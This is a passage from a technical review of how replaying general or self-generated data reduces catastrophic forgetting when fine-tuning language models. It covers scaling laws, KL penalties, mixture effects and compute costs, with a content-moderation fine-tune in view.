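Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how little replay can be enough. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and code. They varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the replayed share from 0 to 5%, which made 1,500 runs in all. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and this formula predicts it:

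$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$L_{\text{pt}}^0$ and $L_{\text{pt}}$ are the losses on pretraining text before and after fine-tuning. $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and $p$ the share of replayed data in the mixture. The researchers fitted the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each kind of text. All five constants are positive, so forgetting grows with the amount of new text and shrinks with the size of the model.

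In the formula, replaying a share $p$ has the same effect as multiplying the model's size by $1 + Bp$, so a larger $B$ means replay is more effective. For code, $B$ is 1,512, so 1% replay protects a model as if it had about 16 times as many weights.

The next table gives the rise in loss that the formula predicts for a model with 334 million weights and 3 million tokens of new text. The last column leaves out $E$, which replay can't change.

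| New text | Rise without replay | Rise with 1% replay | Avoidable part prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.20 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Emails | 0.15 | 0.08 | 73% |
| Code | 0.12 | 0.06 | 82% |
| Wikipedia | 0.08 | 0.07 | 51% |

Replay helped least with Wikipedia, which caused little forgetting because it resembles the pretraining text. $E$, at 0.05 or 0.06, accounts for most of the rise that remains in each row. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher one undoes some of the benefit, even if the model trains only on pretraining text.

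The formula's average error is 0.49% of the loss, or about 0.015 if the loss is about 3. An error of that size hardly matters for mathematics, but it is about half of the avoidable rise in loss for Wikipedia.

The share of replayed data had little effect on the model's loss on the new text. A small share sometimes lowered this loss because replay slows overfitting, but too large a share raised it again.

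A moderation team shouldn't copy the 1% figure directly. In one of these runs, the model reached its best score on the new text after about 1,800 updates, which included about 600,000 replayed tokens. For a run on 1,800 tweets, 1% would be 18 general examples, which can't cover much of what a model knows. When Bethune and colleagues limited the amount of distinct replay text in long runs, the model overfitted to that text and forgot more. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also found less forgetting when the same amount of replay covered a wider range of facts.

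These were base models trained to predict text, and a rise in loss doesn't translate directly into wrong answers. But a small amount of replay has also protected a skill learned through fine-tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model that had learned reasoning from repeated solutions lost 36.1 points during later training on ordinary instructions. It lost only 3.8 points when 2 of every 32 examples came from its earlier reasoning data.

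### Letting the model write the replay data

Few developers have the data their starting model was trained on. Marek and colleagues instead had the model write a substitute by giving it only the marker that begins a document and letting it continue. Although Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is tuned for conversation, it produced text much like pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

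Text the model generated itself protected its abilities as well as real data did. The tiny transformer had forgotten each arithmetic task while learning the next, but it kept all of them once the researchers added examples it had generated. They also took a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of general text, and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With a strong KL penalty ($\lambda = 10$), self-generated text prevented forgetting as well as real pretraining text did. In the Verilog experiment, it worked as well as the OLMo text.

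On self-generated text, ordinary replay and the KL penalty update the model in the same direction on average, because the starting model's probabilities determine how often each token appears. The KL penalty's updates are less noisy because it uses the probabilities of all tokens, like soft labels, while ordinary replay treats each sampled token as the only right answer, like a hard label.

### Limited capacity

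Replay can't prevent forgetting if a model has no capacity left for new material. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and compared it with one trained on 20 tokens per weight. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve only by getting worse at English. In related runs, small or heavily trained models with a strong penalty didn't reach the Spanish target within 100 epochs.

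A language model can store an estimated 2 to 4 bits per weight, so the 6-million-weight model can hold at most about 3 megabytes. Spanish takes up a good part of that.

Moderation labels take up almost none of a model's capacity. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so 1,800 labels contain at most 1,800 bits, while a model with 8 billion weights can store at least 16 billion bits. If a moderation run causes forgetting, lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, so replay has a good chance of working. However, the capacity experiments used very small models, so the limit for larger ones is less certain.

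Marek and colleagues also found that replay reduces the need for a low learning rate. Lower rates limited forgetting in their small models, but halving an already low rate roughly doubled the number of updates needed to learn the new task. With replay, they could train the models at a high rate without the extra forgetting it otherwise causes.

### Reconstructing private instruction data

Text that resembles web pages gives a model little practice in following instructions, and most companies keep their instruction data private. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang reconstruct a likely version of this data from the model itself:

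1. Give Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues with a plausible instruction, because instructions followed that marker in its training data.
2. Repeat this until there are 100,000 instructions.
3. Have three models, one of them Llama itself, write three replies each to every instruction.
4. Have the same three models score all nine replies from 1 to 5, and keep the reply with the highest average.
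5. Mix the result with data for the new task. Ding and Wang used 83% general data and 17% medical questions.

Llama averaged 39.00 on four general tests before this training and 39.21 after it. When public instruction datasets replaced the reconstructed one, the average fell to between 35.91 and 38.81. The score on the hardest mathematics problems fell the most, from 23.3 to as low as 15.4.

The slight improvement over the starting model is probably due to chance. It comes entirely from one instruction-following test, where the score rose by 0.9 points and the standard error is about 1.7. Much of the method may also be unnecessary. When Llama alone wrote a single reply to each reconstructed instruction, without scoring, the average was 38.81, the same as with the best public dataset.

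Ding and Wang report no run on medical questions alone, so we can't tell how much forgetting those questions would have caused. Some of the public datasets may have caused part of the loss, as the OLMo text did in the Verilog experiment. The results also leave out medical scores, so we don't know how making 83% of the data general affected medical performance.

When a model's original training data is public, a developer can combine it with text generated by the model. In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, to the Welsh language, British customs and work in a computer terminal. Replayed examples made up 22% of the training examples, and came partly from Nemotron's original data and partly from its own replies.

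Drayson chose the terminal examples by the model's uncertainty, keeping the 30,000 of 226,000 recorded sessions on which Nemotron's predictions had the highest entropy. After training, the model completed 29 of 55 terminal tasks (52.7%), up from 24 (43.6%). Its score on grade-school word problems went from 93.6% to 94.0%, and its instruction-following scores held steady or rose slightly.

A model can therefore be trained on uncertain examples and still keep its general abilities. But Drayson reports no run of the large model without replay. He trained it gently, with LoRA, a low learning rate and a single epoch, so it might have kept those abilities anyway.

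### When one kind of data helps or hurts another

General data can also interfere with the new task. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on mathematics, code and general conversations. Training on all three together usually gave better scores than training on one alone when they used only 1/256 of each dataset, but tended to give lower scores when they used the full datasets.

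The researchers also tried training in two stages, first on mathematics and code, then on conversations. The models forgot much of their mathematics in the second stage. The researchers remedied this by adding 1/256 of the mathematics and code data to the conversations. In the table, the general score is a rating out of 10 by GPT-4, and the other scores are percentages.

| Training | 7B: mathematics | Code | General | 33B: mathematics | Code | General |
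|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the matching kind of data | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| Everything mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Two stages, no replay | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| Two stages, with replay | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

Replaying less than half a per cent of the old data recovered 9 of the 16.5 points that the smaller model had lost in mathematics, and 12 of the larger model's 13.7. Replay didn't lower the general rating. The improvements in code are less certain because they amount to only a few problems in a small test.

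Dong and colleagues concluded that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio between them. A moderation team is in a similar position at the start of the second stage, because the model's makers have already taught it general skills and the team wants to add moderation without losing those skills.

More recent work shows that the choice of general data also matters. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight kinds of exercises from a set of neuroscience papers and fine-tuned models 751 times. Each run in the main experiments used exactly 6,000 examples, so more of one kind meant fewer of the others. They then tested the models on a kind of exercise missing from the models' training data.

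Some kinds of exercise affected each other in opposite ways. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, replacing an average kind of exercise with definitions raised accuracy on questions that combine several facts by 5.3 points, while adding those questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. Critiques of research methods were the most harmful. Training on equal parts of the seven kinds other than combined-fact questions raised accuracy on those questions only from 20% to 22%, but leaving out the critiques and two other kinds raised it to 34%.

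Adding every available kind of general data by default is therefore risky. A team that replays general data should check whether its model's moderation scores have dropped and, if they have, try removing one kind of data at a time.

### What replay costs

If replay makes up a share $\rho$ of the training data and the amount of new data stays the same, training takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps as it would without replay. Kotha and Liang (2026) give this formula in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* and consider the extra steps acceptable for most fine-tuning. The table applies the formula to the mixtures described above.

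| Source | Replay share | Training steps | General abilities | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | 1% | × 1.01 | Most avoidable loss prevented | Almost unchanged |
| Drayson | 22% | × 1.28 | Kept | Improved, no run without replay |
| AWS | 25% | × 1.33 | 27 of 28 points saved | About a third of the gain lost |
| Ding and Wang | 83% | × 5.9 | Kept | Not reported |

A KL penalty requires running the starting model on the same text. Riemer and colleagues estimate that this increases computation by half if the penalty applies to every example. They assume that the backward pass, which works out the weight changes, takes no more computation than the forward pass. By the more common estimate that it takes twice as much, the increase is a third. Marek and colleagues limited the extra computation by making each replay batch a quarter of the size of the main one. With LoRA,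 the penalty needs no second copy of the model in memory, because switching off the adapter gives the starting model.

Replaying general data takes little compute when the fine-tuning set is a few thousand short posts. Choosing the ratio is harder, partly because replay's share of the examples can be very different from its share of the tokens. Suppose a batch contains 99 posts with one-token verdicts and one general instruction with a 300-token reply. Replay is 1% of the examples but supplies 300 of the 399 answer tokens. If the training software averages the loss over tokens, that single reply gets about three quarters of the weight, and the model learns moderation much more slowly than the developer intended. Averaging the loss within each example first, and then across examples, avoids this.

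The best ratio also varies from task to task. A sample configuration in AWS's documentation sets the customer's share at 50%, compared with 75% in the comment experiment. *Entropic Control for Homeostatic Optimization* (2026) tested ratios of replayed to new examples from 4:1 to 1:4. Accuracy on the new mathematics task was highest at 1:2, so a larger share of new data did not always improve it.

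To save money, a developer can look for the replay ratio on a smaller model. Drayson chose his mixture with a 4-billion-parameter version of Nemotron, and *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) trains a small controller on a small model, then uses it to adjust the replay for a large one.

Replay can also improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang pretrained 150-million-parameter models on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. With the best proportion of replayed data, the models learned as much as they would have from 1.87 times as many instruction tokens without replay. The factor was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. In 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by 2%.

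This benefit depended on how unfamiliar the new material was. For code, it disappeared once three quarters of the new data had already appeared during pretraining. Insults and arguments about them are common on the web, so a moderation team probably shouldn't expect replay to improve its classifier. The team could more realistically aim to keep the model's other abilities while giving up less of the gain than AWS did.
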